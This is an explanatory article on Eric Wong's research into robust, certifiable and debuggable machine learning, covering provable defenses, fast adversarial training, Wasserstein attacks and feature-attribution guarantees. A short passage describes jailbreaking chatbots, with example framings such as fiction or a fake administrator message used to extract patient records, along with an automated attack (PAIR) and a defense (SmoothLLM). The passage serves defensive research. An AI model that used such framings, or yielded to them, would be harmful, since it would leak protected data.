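# Eric Wong's research program on robust and debuggable machine learning at Penn

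## What is Eric Wong's research program trying to achieve?

Eric Wong is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) who studies the reliability of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. His research starts from a question at the top of his *Curriculum Vitae* (Wong, 2025): how can anyone be sure that a deep learning model is "actually doing what we want"? Deep learning models are neural networks with many layers, and they underlie most current AI, from image classifiers to chatbots. People can't answer Wong's question by reading a model's code, because no one wrote down how the model reaches its answers.

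Eric Wong's group at Penn, the Brachio Lab, aims to make machine learning systems reliable and explainable "in a verifiable or provable way". It works with cosmologists and surgeons so that experts outside computer science can understand and use the guarantees. Wong joined Penn as an assistant professor in 2022. He had completed a PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, where Zico Kolter advised him from 2015 to 2020, and then, according to Penn's Department of Computer and Information Science (Penn CIS), a postdoc at MIT under Aleksander Madry. In an interview during his first semester at Penn, Wong told Penn CIS that it was "only a matter of time" before an unlucky combination of circumstances led a deployed AI system into a catastrophic accident. In his course that semester, students broke AI systems and then repaired them.

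### The reliability stack

Wong gives the fullest account of his plan in a research statement titled *The Reliability Stack for Machine Learning*. The statement is undated, but he wrote it at MIT and cites a preprint from October 2021. He argues that machine learning systems excel in the settings they were trained for but often struggle when the setting changes. Vision systems in cars perform poorly in bad weather, and medical diagnosis models lose accuracy when they move to a new hospital. One of the studies he cites for the hospital claim concerns pneumonia in chest X-rays, which is the running example below, though its details here are illustrative.

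Suppose a classifier trained on hospital A's chest X-rays labels 95 out of 100 new films correctly there, but only 80 out of 100 at hospital B. Wong's "stack" addresses this kind of failure in four steps: diagnosing the fault, specifying the changes the model must withstand, verifying that it withstands them, and training it to do so.

Diagnosis comes first because hospital B does not yet know what went wrong. Perhaps hospital A X-rayed its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a letter in the corner of the film, and the classifier learned to look for the letter. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, meaning a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. More testing at hospital A would never expose it, since the letter does predict the answer there. Wong argues more generally that people know a system is reliable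 only in the ways they thought to measure. In the abstract of his MIT-era talk *Debuggable Deep Networks*, he wrote that the basic design of deep learning models is at odds with the way engineers normally debug. A programmer can step through a conventional program line by line, but a network consists of millions of learned numbers. To address this, Wong, Shibani Santurkar and Madry at MIT gave the network a sparse final layer that a person can inspect.

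Specification means writing down which changes a model must be robust to. Hospital B's scanner, for example, may produce brighter, noisier or slightly rotated images. The stated set of changes is called the *threat model*, or the "perturbation set" in Wong's statement. Researchers most often choose a simple kind of noise in which each pixel's value may rise or fall by at most some small amount ε. This is easy to handle mathematically, but Wong acknowledges that it leaves a "significant disconnect between research and practice", because a new scanner does not change images that way. He and Kolter therefore proposed learning the set from data when no one can write the change as a formula, and applied the idea to changes such as lighting and weather.

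For the hospital, verification means trying to prove that no change permitted by a given threat model will alter the label of a given X-ray. Such a proof is a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that a model's output will not change, or will rarely change, under stated conditions. Training adjusts the model so that it withstands more of the permitted changes. Wong's work at Carnegie Mellon combined verification and training. The quantity he computed to certify a network was differentiable, meaning that a training algorithm can work out how to adjust each number in the network to improve that quantity, so networks could be trained to improve the guarantee directly.

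Wong describes the four jobs as a cycle that developers repeat, and when he wrote the statement he hoped it would eventually become an automatic pipeline with little human intervention. None of the projects he describes there takes one system through all four jobs. The closest is probably a neural network that Wong and colleagues built at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2019 and 2020 to stand in for a physical sensor in the fuel injection system of truck engines. They proved a limit on its worst-case error under conservative estimates of the noise in the real sensors. This threat model had a physical meaning, unlike an arbitrary ε on pixels. Wong did his own research in roughly the reverse of the order he recommends. He began with guarantees and robust training, moved on to richer specifications, and worked on diagnostic tools only once he reached MIT.

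### Why the defender has the harder job

The hardest test for a classifier is an input designed to fool it. An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a fraudster with access to hospital B's image files could alter an X-ray too slightly for a radiologist to notice and change the model's prediction from "pneumonia" to "healthy". Wong notes that such attacks can reduce a system's accuracy to 0%. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a given attack.

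Wong argues that robustness matters even to a hospital that no one is attacking, because a model that gives very different answers to two almost identical images is unreliable in a basic way, whoever made the second image. The argument is fair, but it doesn't show that a model hardened against pixel noise will cope with images from a new scanner. Wong therefore treats specification as a separate task.

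An attacker has an easier task than a defender. Suppose a classifier f is given an X-ray x with correct label y, and the threat model Δ(x) is the set of all images the attacker may turn x into. The attacker needs only one image x′ in Δ(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y, while the defender needs f(x′) = y for every x′ in Δ(x). Even a tiny threat model can contain a huge number of images. If the attacker may move each pixel of a 224-by-224 grayscale image up one shade, down one shade, or not at all, Δ(x) contains 3^50,176 images, a number with almost 24,000 digits. A defender who tests a million of them without a failure learns something about typical changes but almost nothing about the worst one.

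For this reason, a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Wong recounts an arms race in which stronger attacks broke the vast majority of proposed defenses. Certificates avoid this problem because they cover all of Δ(x), including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Wong and Kolter's provable defenses provided such certificates for small image classifiers, at about the same time as separate work by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang.

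Attacks give an upper bound on a classifier's robustness, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose hospital B runs an attack on 100 X-rays and the classifier still labels 60 correctly, while a certification method can prove that 45 of those 60 are safe. The number that would survive the best possible attack is then between 45 and 60. The other 15 may be safe images that the method is too crude to certify, or a stronger attack might make the classifier mislabel them. A certificate covers only changes within the threat model, and it guarantees that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct.

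### From the stack to three themes

By 2026 Wong had regrouped his work under the themes of adversarial safety, interpretability with guarantees, and formal assurances for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. He kept the stack's attack-and-defense thinking and its preference for certificates. The biggest change is in what he tests, which in the statement was nearly always a classifier and its label but may now be a chatbot's refusal, an explanation, or a line of written reasoning.

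Adversarial safety extends the contest between attackers and defenders to language models. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content it was trained to refuse. If hospital B ran a chatbot trained not to disclose patient records, a jailbreak might present the request as fiction or as a message from the system's administrator. Wong lists a 2023 keynote whose title, "Adversarial Prompting: Return of the Adversarial Example", connects such prompts to the earlier attacks. In both cases, an attacker needs only one input that works.

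The mathematics transfers less well to chatbots, because an attacker can type anything and there is no small ε to confine the search. Failure is also harder to recognize. An image has a correct label to check against, but a chatbot's reply does not, so researchers use a *judge*, a classifier or model that decides whether the reply really contains the forbidden content and counts as a successful jailbreak. Wong and his Penn colleagues have developed PAIR, an automated attack, and SmoothLLM, a defense. The theme also includes machine unlearning, which means removing unwanted knowledge such as copyrighted text from a trained model, and theoretical work on how language models come to break the rules in their instructions.

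The work on interpretability with guarantees grew out of the debugging strand. It usually studies *feature attributions*, which are explanations that score or select the parts of an input that mattered to a prediction. For the pneumonia classifier, an attribution might highlight a patch of lung, which would reassure a doctor worried about the letter in the corner. But the highlighting can mislead. The lab's blog, DebugML, gives an example with a photograph of a sea turtle. LIME, a widely used attribution tool, selected image regions that were enough on their own for the classifier to answer "sea turtle". When the researchers revealed three more regions, the answer changed to "coral reef". If the selected regions had explained the prediction, a little extra context should not have changed it. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides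 a certificate of stability, which is a guaranteed estimate of how often the prediction stays the same when a few more features are revealed. The guarantee has a similar form to those in the earlier work but no longer involves an attacker.

The third theme has the least precedent in the statement. One branch of it combines neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, much of it with Mayur Naik's group at Penn. Another tries to certify reasoning. Language models often write out their steps before answering, and one early slip can spoil everything after it. Weiqiu You, Anton Xue and colleagues, Wong among them, built a checker called ARES for this problem, which they describe on DebugML. It relies on an entailment model, a language model that estimates the probability that a conclusion follows from given premises, and it works in this order:

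1. Draw N random subsets of the facts given in the problem, including each fact with a probability that reflects how far one trusts it.
2. For the first step of the reasoning, ask the entailment model how likely that step is to follow from each subset. The average over the N subsets is the step's score.
3. Add the step to each subset with the probability just estimated for that subset, then move to the next step.

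A step with a low score rarely enters the subsets, so it is rarely used as a premise for later steps. In one synthetic test, the chain of reasoning used a nonexistent rule and then applied a real rule to the result. ARES scored both steps 0.00. A language model asked to judge the steps directly caught the invented rule but scored the next step 1.00, because that step did follow from the one before it.

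The guarantee covers only sampling error. If N is at least log(2/δ)/(2ε²), then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimated score is within ε of the exact one, where ε is now a margin of error rather than a change in pixels. For a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence, 185 samples are enough, however long the chain. The guarantee is narrower than "certified reasoning" suggests, because the exact score is itself defined by the entailment model's outputs. If those outputs are wrong about what follows from what, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong score. The advantage over other checkers was largest on the synthetic tests, which the researchers had built to contain errors that spread. On DeltaBench, one of two more natural benchmarks, simply asking a language model to judge did as well. All of these comparisons used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

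"Guarantee" has taken on a somewhat looser meaning since Wong's time at Carnegie Mellon. The early certificates covered every change in a set, while the newer ones often bound a probability by sampling, which takes less computation and works on models whose internals are inaccessible. Specification is no longer a separate theme, but it remains part of the work. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), a Penn thesis co-advised by Rajeev Alur and Wong, is subtitled "Specification, Verification, and Explanation", which is close to the old stack with explanation in place of debugging.

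### What the grants pay for

Two grants that Wong leads alone, both begun in June 2025, show where he plans to take his research next. The larger is a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, which Wong lists at $675,000 through May 2030. It funds work on certified explanations, which NSF's project summary divides into two parts. The first develops tools for verifying feature attributions: formal specifications of what a good explanation must satisfy, computable lower bounds, and probabilistic certificates. The second designs models whose explanations are easy to verify, using different methods depending on how much of the underlying model the user can see. For users with full access, Wong plans differentiable certificates, which he also used for robust classifiers. For users who see only inputs and outputs, such as a hospital that rents its classifier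 over the internet, he plans methods that need nothing more. The work is to be tested in cosmology, surgery and psychology.

The other grant is an AI2050 fellowship from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, worth $450,000 through May 2027, for work on robust generative AI, which produces text and images. According to Schmidt Sciences' page on Eric Wong, the work is motivated by the misuse of generative models, which people have used to extort and harass victims and which can disclose personal data without consent. The title of Wong's project, "Towards Robust Generative AI with Adaptive Risk Evaluations", suggests that it focuses more on testing than on proof.

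Wong shares his larger grants with other researchers. He is one of eight investigators on a $6.85 million project on explainable AI for personalized medical treatment, which runs to 2028 and is funded by ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. He is also part of a $4 million project on trustworthy explanations for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

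## How did Wong's early work make image classifiers robust, and where did it fall short?

At Carnegie Mellon, Wong approached robustness as an optimization problem. Ordinary training searches for weights, the adjustable numbers in a network, that give a low loss on the training examples. The loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. Robust training searches for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the most damaging change that the threat model allows:

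min_θ Σ_i max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

Here θ is the set of weights, f_θ is the classifier, x_i and y_i are the i-th training image and its label, and ℓ is the loss. Δ is the threat model, now written as the set of changes δ that the attacker may add to an image. These are usually the changes that alter each pixel's value by at most ε.

The attacker's problem is to find the inner maximum. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Wong worked on two substitutes. A provable defense replaces the maximum with an upper bound, so a network that does well on the bound does well against every permitted attack. Adversarial training uses the loss on whatever adversarial example an attack finds. That loss can be far below the true maximum, and the network may then learn to resist only the attack it trained on.

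The results below date from 2017 to 2022 and come from image classifiers that were small even then. They show how the methods developed but don't indicate the best robustness available in 2026.

### Enclosing every possible output

Applying every change in Δ to one image would produce a set of network outputs, each with one score per class. This set has a complicated, dented shape that is hard to search. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) enclosed it in a larger convex set, one without dents or holes, where the worst point is much easier to find. If the correct class has the highest score at that point, no permitted change can alter the label.

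The dents come from the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose one unit's input must lie between −1 and 3. The unit's graph is flat from −1 to 0 and then rises to 3. Wong and Kolter allowed the output to lie anywhere between that bent line and a straight line joining its two ends. For an input of 1, the real unit outputs 1, while the relaxed unit may output anything from 1 to 1.5. If the input range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the graph is straight and the relaxation is exact.

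With every unit relaxed, finding the point where the correct class has its smallest lead over a rival becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one for every image and every rival class would still take too long. But every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any permitted solution to the dual gives a lower bound on the lead. Wong and Kolter showed that the dual has almost the same form as backpropagation, the backward pass used in ordinary training. One modified backward pass therefore gives a valid but somewhat pessimistic bound. If the bound is positive for every rival, the image has a certificate. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives the input ranges that the relaxation needs. Every step is differentiable, so Wong and Kolter could train networks on the bound.

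They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.1 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The table gives error rates for the same kind of network trained in two ways.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.07% | 50.01% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Provably robust | 1.80% | 3.93% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

The robust network's true worst-case error lies between 4.11%, the error under PGD, and 5.82%, the upper bound for any attack within the threat model. For the ordinary network, the method could not certify any images, even though PGD failed on about 18% of them. The relaxation is mainly tight enough to be useful on networks trained to make it tight. A separate method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang guaranteed an error of at most 35% on the same task, but applied only to networks with two layers.

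The guarantee reduced accuracy more on harder images. On Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing instead of digits, robust training raised the ordinary error from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the certified limit was 34.53%. Training was also slow. The MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. The calculation needs roughly one pass through the network for every number in the input, plus more passes for every ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative. A 224-by-224 color image contains 150,528 numbers, and Wong and Kolter called the method "completely infeasible" at that scale.

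Wong, Kolter and colleagues at Bosch extended the approach in 2018 to larger networks with components that practitioners used, such as residual connections, which let information skip layers. In 2021 Shaoru Chen, Wong, Kolter and Mahyar Fazlyab built a solver that ran on graphics processors and computed tighter bounds. But the guarantees still came with lower accuracy. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) reused one of the certified networks from 2018 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The network had been trained to withstand changes of only 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and white, and labeled 66% of unaltered photographs correctly. A larger, ordinary network labeled 94.7% correctly.

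### Adversarial training in six minutes

Adversarial training gave better robust accuracy than provable defenses in practice, but it was also slow. A seven-step PGD attack requires seven extra gradient computations, each finding how the loss changes with every pixel, before the network can learn from an image. FGSM needs only one, but researchers had dismissed it for training because the resulting networks had no resistance to PGD.

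Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that a small modification made FGSM training work. They noticed that a recent accelerated method, known as "free" adversarial training, began each attack from the previous perturbation, while classic FGSM began from the unaltered image. They guessed that any nonzero start would do, and used a random one. For each training image, their method works as follows:

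1. Change every pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this altered image, and move every pixel by 1.25ε in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Clip any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Update the network's weights using the resulting image.

For example, if ε = 8/255, the step is 10/255, and two pixels might both start at +3/255. If increasing the first pixel's value raises the loss, the step moves it to +13/255 and clipping returns it to +8/255. If decreasing the second pixel's value raises the loss, the step moves it to −7/255, which is within the permitted range and needs no clipping. Classic FGSM would have put the two pixels at +8/255 and −8/255.

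On CIFAR-10 at this radius, FGSM training from a zero start produced a network with 0% robust accuracy against PGD. A random start with a step of 8/255 raised this to 44%, and a step of 10/255 raised it to 46%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to 0%. Because FGSM is a weak attack, Wong and colleagues checked that the robustness was real by running an exact verifier on small MNIST networks. The verifier proved 96.8% of test images safe at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

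The method is best known for its speed. It reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes, whereas the public code for the original PGD method took almost 83 hours on the same hardware. That comparison is loose because the original code used a different network, and FGSM accounted for only a minor part of the saving. The team had also borrowed two tricks from a competition in fast ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same tricks, PGD training reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so switching from PGD to FGSM made training less than three times as fast. When PGD training ran for 69 minutes, it reached 50.7%, several points above any FGSM result in the paper.

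The result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, mattered at least as much to researchers without large computing budgets. The team trained a classifier with 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. "Free" adversarial training took 52 hours to do the same, or 39 hours with lower-precision arithmetic.

### Why the fast method collapses

Wong and colleagues coined the term *catastrophic overfitting* for the failure that had discredited FGSM training. Accuracy against PGD attacks rises normally at first, then drops to zero, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data). They proposed that classic FGSM fails because it changes each pixel by the full ±ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. They suggested that a random start would fix this by spreading the training examples across the whole threat model.

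Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* and rejected it. They ran PGD training but changed every pixel of every adversarial example by exactly +ε or −ε. If smaller changes mattered, robustness should have fallen, but it was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. In the example above, one of the two pixels ended at 7/255 instead of 8/255. They showed that, for a random start and a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)). With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. They therefore tried classic FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7/255, and got 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% they measured for the random-start method. Both figures come from runs stopped before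 any collapse.

Length matters because FGSM computes the gradient once and relies on it pointing the right way across the whole permitted range. It does if the loss is close to linear there, which is more likely over a short distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how consistent the direction was with *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In one CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, while accuracy against PGD fell from 40% to 0% and accuracy against FGSM jumped from 44% to 87%. The network had become so irregular around each image that a single gradient no longer led to a damaging change, so it resisted FGSM, the attack used in training, without becoming robust.

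A shorter perturbation only raises the perturbation limit at which this collapse happens. With the random start, FGSM training worked up to 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty to the training loss, called GradAlign, equal to one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made FGSM training about three times slower. At that rate, Wong and colleagues' 25-second epoch would take about 76 seconds, compared with 105 for PGD, so FGSM would lose much of its speed advantage. The criticism applies less to the ImageNet result, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse there at 2/255 or 4/255.

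Longer training causes the collapse too. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran the random-start method 25 times with a conventional 100-epoch learning-rate schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. They also checked a successful short run every ten batches instead of once per epoch, and found that robust accuracy had collapsed there as well but recovered within a few batches. They concluded that the random start helps a network recover from collapses but doesn't entirely prevent them. To fix this, they tested the network against PGD at regular intervals and switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped.

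In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced a fix that required less computation. They saved the perturbations from earlier in training and used them as starting points, so each new attack began from a change that had already been harmful. The best version accumulated information from all previous epochs. Combined with a penalty that kept the network's predictions similar before and after the new step, it reached 54% accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 and did not collapse. The method needs storage for the starting points but no extra gradient computations. Wong and colleagues were right that one-step attacks can be enough for training, but their random start was a fragile way to achieve it.

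Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a network trained with PGD can keep improving on adversarial versions of its training images while getting worse on adversarial versions of new ones. In their CIFAR-10 example, robust error on test images rose from 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, to 51.4% by the end of training. They called this *robust overfitting*. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it develops gradually and also affects networks trained with a strong attack. GradAlign did not prevent it, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw slightly worse test robustness when they trained with it beyond 30 epochs.

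The practical lesson was to stop training early. Li and colleagues report that Rice, Wong and Kolter showed that almost all recent refinements of PGD training did no better than the basic method with early stopping. Several years of apparent progress in algorithms may have come largely from better choices about when to stop training.

### Changes other than pixel noise

All of these methods rely on a limit on how much each pixel can change, which excludes even a small shift of the image. If a white digit on a black background moves one pixel to the right, the image looks almost the same to a person, but some pixels along the digit's edge switch from black to white, the largest change a pixel can undergo.

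In their 2019 paper, Wong and colleagues proposed a threat model in which such shifts are cheap. It treats an image as piles of brightness, or "pixel mass", and charges the attacker for moving it. The cost is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance:

d(x, y) = min_Π Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij

Π_ij is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between them. The moves must turn image x into image y, and the minimum is the smallest possible sum of brightness moved times distance. The total brightness is scaled to 1, so moving the whole digit by one pixel gives a sum of 1, and a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the brightness by one pixel.

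After each step, PGD must return the image to the permitted set. With pixel noise, simple clipping does this. With a Wasserstein budget, the attacker must find the nearest image within the budget, which involves over a million possible moves for each color channel of a 32-by-32 image. Wong and colleagues solved an approximate version by adding a term that favors spreading brightness over many routes. This lets a fast procedure, Sinkhorn iteration, find the moves by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until the totals match the images. Their *projected Sinkhorn* method adds a third adjustment that keeps the Wasserstein distance within the budget. To save more time, they allowed brightness to move only within a 5-by-5 window.

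With a budget of 0.1, the attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 80.7%. Wong and Kolter's certificates didn't help, because their method begins with a range for each pixel. An attacker can empty or fill any single pixel using little of the budget, by moving brightness to or from its neighbors, so every pixel's range becomes as wide as possible. The calculation then has to allow for all pixels reaching their extremes at once, although that would exceed the budget.

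The 76% figure was far too high. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, showed that projected Sinkhorn pulls images back much too far toward the original. In a simple test that should have ended at a distance of 0.5, it stopped between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the settings. They replaced it with an exact projection. With a budget of just 0.005, the new attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 3.4% accuracy, while the strongest version of the old attack that they could run left it at 65.6%. The original attack had needed about twenty times that budget to do similar damage. When they tested adversarially trained networks with stronger attacks at 0.005, the one trained against the old attack had 41.2% accuracy, and one trained against one of their own attacks had 56.8%.

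In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the threat model. Its definition rescales every image to the same total brightness before measuring distance, so darkening an image does not change the measured distance. When they divided every pixel value by 30, the distance from the originals was zero, but Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 86% of the test images. Hu, Salman and colleagues repaired the definition by requiring total brightness to stay the same. They also built a stronger attack, which at one budget cut the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20%, compared with 82% under the original attack.

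More seriously, Wasserstein robustness may not help with the natural changes that motivated it. Hu and colleagues trained networks against their stronger attack, then tested them on shifted, rotated and blurred images. The training clearly helped only against blur on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy under mild blur from 35% to 70%. On CIFAR-10 images shifted by 10%, the robust network scored 84%, below the ordinary network's 94.5%. Hu and colleagues suggested that the threat model allows too many strange rearrangements of brightness, whereas real shifts and rotations move neighboring pixels together.

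Wong and Kolter (2020) instead learned a threat model from data in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates images, on pairs of images showing the same thing before and after a change. Hospital B, for example, might collect X-rays of the same patients from two scanners. The autoencoder learns to summarize each change as a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and to produce the altered image from the original and the code. Limiting the code to a ball of radius ε gives a threat model, and PGD can search over codes instead of pixels, so existing robust training methods still apply. However, the threat model contains only changes that the autoencoder can generate. If hospital B's pairs included no X-rays from a portable machine, a classifier could be robust to the entire learned set and still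 fail on X-rays taken at a patient's bedside.

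## How can a model's faults be found, and its explanations trusted?

A developer can train a classifier to withstand a change only after realizing that the change matters. Hospital B couldn't correct its pneumonia classifier until it discovered that the classifier uses the letter in the corner of the film. Wong worked at MIT on tools for finding such faults. His group at Penn has tried to establish when people can trust the explanations such tools produce.

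### A final layer that people can read

Most of a deep classifier's layers turn an image into a list of numbers called deep features, each of which responds to some pattern. To score each class, the final layer multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, this layer combines 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it has about two million weights, too many for anyone to read.

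Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and refitted only the final layer, so that each class depended on a few of them. They used the elastic net, a statistical method that penalizes large weights. In its simplest form, which predicts a number instead of a class, it solves this problem:

min_{β, β₀} (1/2N) Σ_i (x_i·β + β₀ − y_i)² + λ [ ((1 − α)/2) Σ_j β_j² + α Σ_j |β_j| ]

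Here x_i is the list of deep features for the i-th of N training examples, y_i is the correct answer, β is the list of weights, and β₀ is a constant. The part before λ measures error, and the part in brackets is the penalty. The sum of absolute values pushes the weights of less useful features to exactly zero, while the sum of squares keeps the solution stable when several features carry similar information. α sets the balance between the two. Raising λ removes more features, so the researchers solved the problem for a range of λ values and kept the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

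The table compares the original layers with the sparse ones. The "top features" columns give the accuracy when each class uses only its ten most heavily weighted features for images, or its top five for text.

| Task | Original, all features | Original, top features | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.0% | 58.5% | 72.2% | 69.8% |
| Places-10 scenes | 83.3% | 83.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
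| Sentiment of sentences | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Sparsity lowered accuracy by less than two points on ImageNet but by almost six on Places-10. Looking only at the original layer's largest weights can mislead. On the sentiment task, that layer's top five features did little better than chance, and the remaining features reached 91.3% accuracy without them.

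A short list of features helps only if people can tell what each feature responds to. For text, Wong and colleagues used LIME to find the words that activated a feature most. For images, they also generated pictures that activated it as strongly as possible. They applied the method to Debiased-BERT, a comment filter that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of toxicity. Identity words made up 43% of the words displayed for the features that indicated a harmless comment, which suggested that the filter had acquired the opposite bias. When Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse model had caught, 74.4% of them passed as non-toxic. With the filter's original final layer, 62.2% passed, so the fault did not come from the new layer.

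They also tested whether people could predict an image classifier's behavior from its features. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw pictures of five features that the classifier used for one class, with their weights but not the class's name. They then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. An answer was correct if the classifier gave that photograph the highest probability of belonging to the class. Over 1,000 tasks, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original one. Guessing would give 33.3%.

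That is a large improvement, although people still misjudged the model in more than a third of cases. The method also leaves every layer before the last as opaque as before. The pictures of features in the main paper come from adversarially trained networks, because pictures from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret.

### When hiding part of an image changes the answer

To explain a classifier's output on an image, LIME makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of regions hidden, and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which regions are visible. A region with a large weight in that linear model counts as important. LIME can't remove a region from an image, so it usually paints the region black or some other color.

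Researchers at MIT, including Wong, and at Microsoft Research showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) that blacking out part of an image can itself change a classifier's prediction. Suppose hospital B blacks out the corner of an X-ray and the prediction changes from "pneumonia" to "healthy". The classifier may have relied on the letter in that corner, or it may be reacting to a kind of black square that was not in its training data.

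The researchers compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and so needs a complete rectangle of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, converts each into a list of numbers called a token, and processes the tokens as a set. Researchers can therefore remove a patch by dropping its token, without painting over that part of the image.

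Blacking out random patches covering half of each image shifted ResNet-50's answers toward a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least prominent patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new answers were largely unrelated to the content. The transformer usually kept its original answer or moved to a related one. Dropping the removed patches' tokens explains only part of the difference, because a transformer with blacked-out pixels also did much better than ResNet-50.

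The bias made LIME nearly useless on ResNet-50. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME with eight different paint colors, the regions it selected agreed with each other little more than random selections would. They also ran a common test of whether an explanation is right, removing the regions it ranked highest and counting how often the prediction changed. ResNet-50's own explanations did no better than random ones on that model, while the transformer's own explanations clearly did best on the transformer.

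Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out largely fixed the problem. But retraining produces a new network, and an explanation of that network may not hold for the one hospital B uses.

### Does the prediction hold when more is revealed?

The explanation of the sea turtle photograph failed a different test, stability. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) called an attribution stable if revealing more features, in any combination, never changes the prediction. They divided each image into 64 patches and selected 16, which leaves 48 hidden patches and about 280 trillion combinations to reveal, too many to check directly.

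They therefore settled for a guarantee about revealing at most r more features, which later work calls *hard stability*. To obtain it, they replaced the classifier with a smoothed version that averages its predictions over many copies of the image. In each copy, every patch stays visible with probability p. Revealing one more patch affects only the copies in which that patch stays visible, so it can change the average probability of any class by at most p. The top class can lose at most p while the runner-up gains at most p, so the lead shrinks by no more than 2p per patch. The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of

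r = (g_A − g_B) / (2p)

where g_A and g_B are the average probabilities of the top two classes when the classifier is shown only the selected patches.

If the smoothed pneumonia classifier gives "pneumonia" 0.8 and "healthy" 0.2, and p is 1/4, then the radius r is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so adding one more patch cannot change the prediction. The gap between the two scores can never exceed 1, so r can be at most 2 when p is 1/4, and p must be 1/2 or less to guarantee anything. Lowering p extends the guarantee but leaves fewer of the selected patches in each copy the classifier receives. With 16 selected patches and p = 1/8, a copy shows two of them on average.

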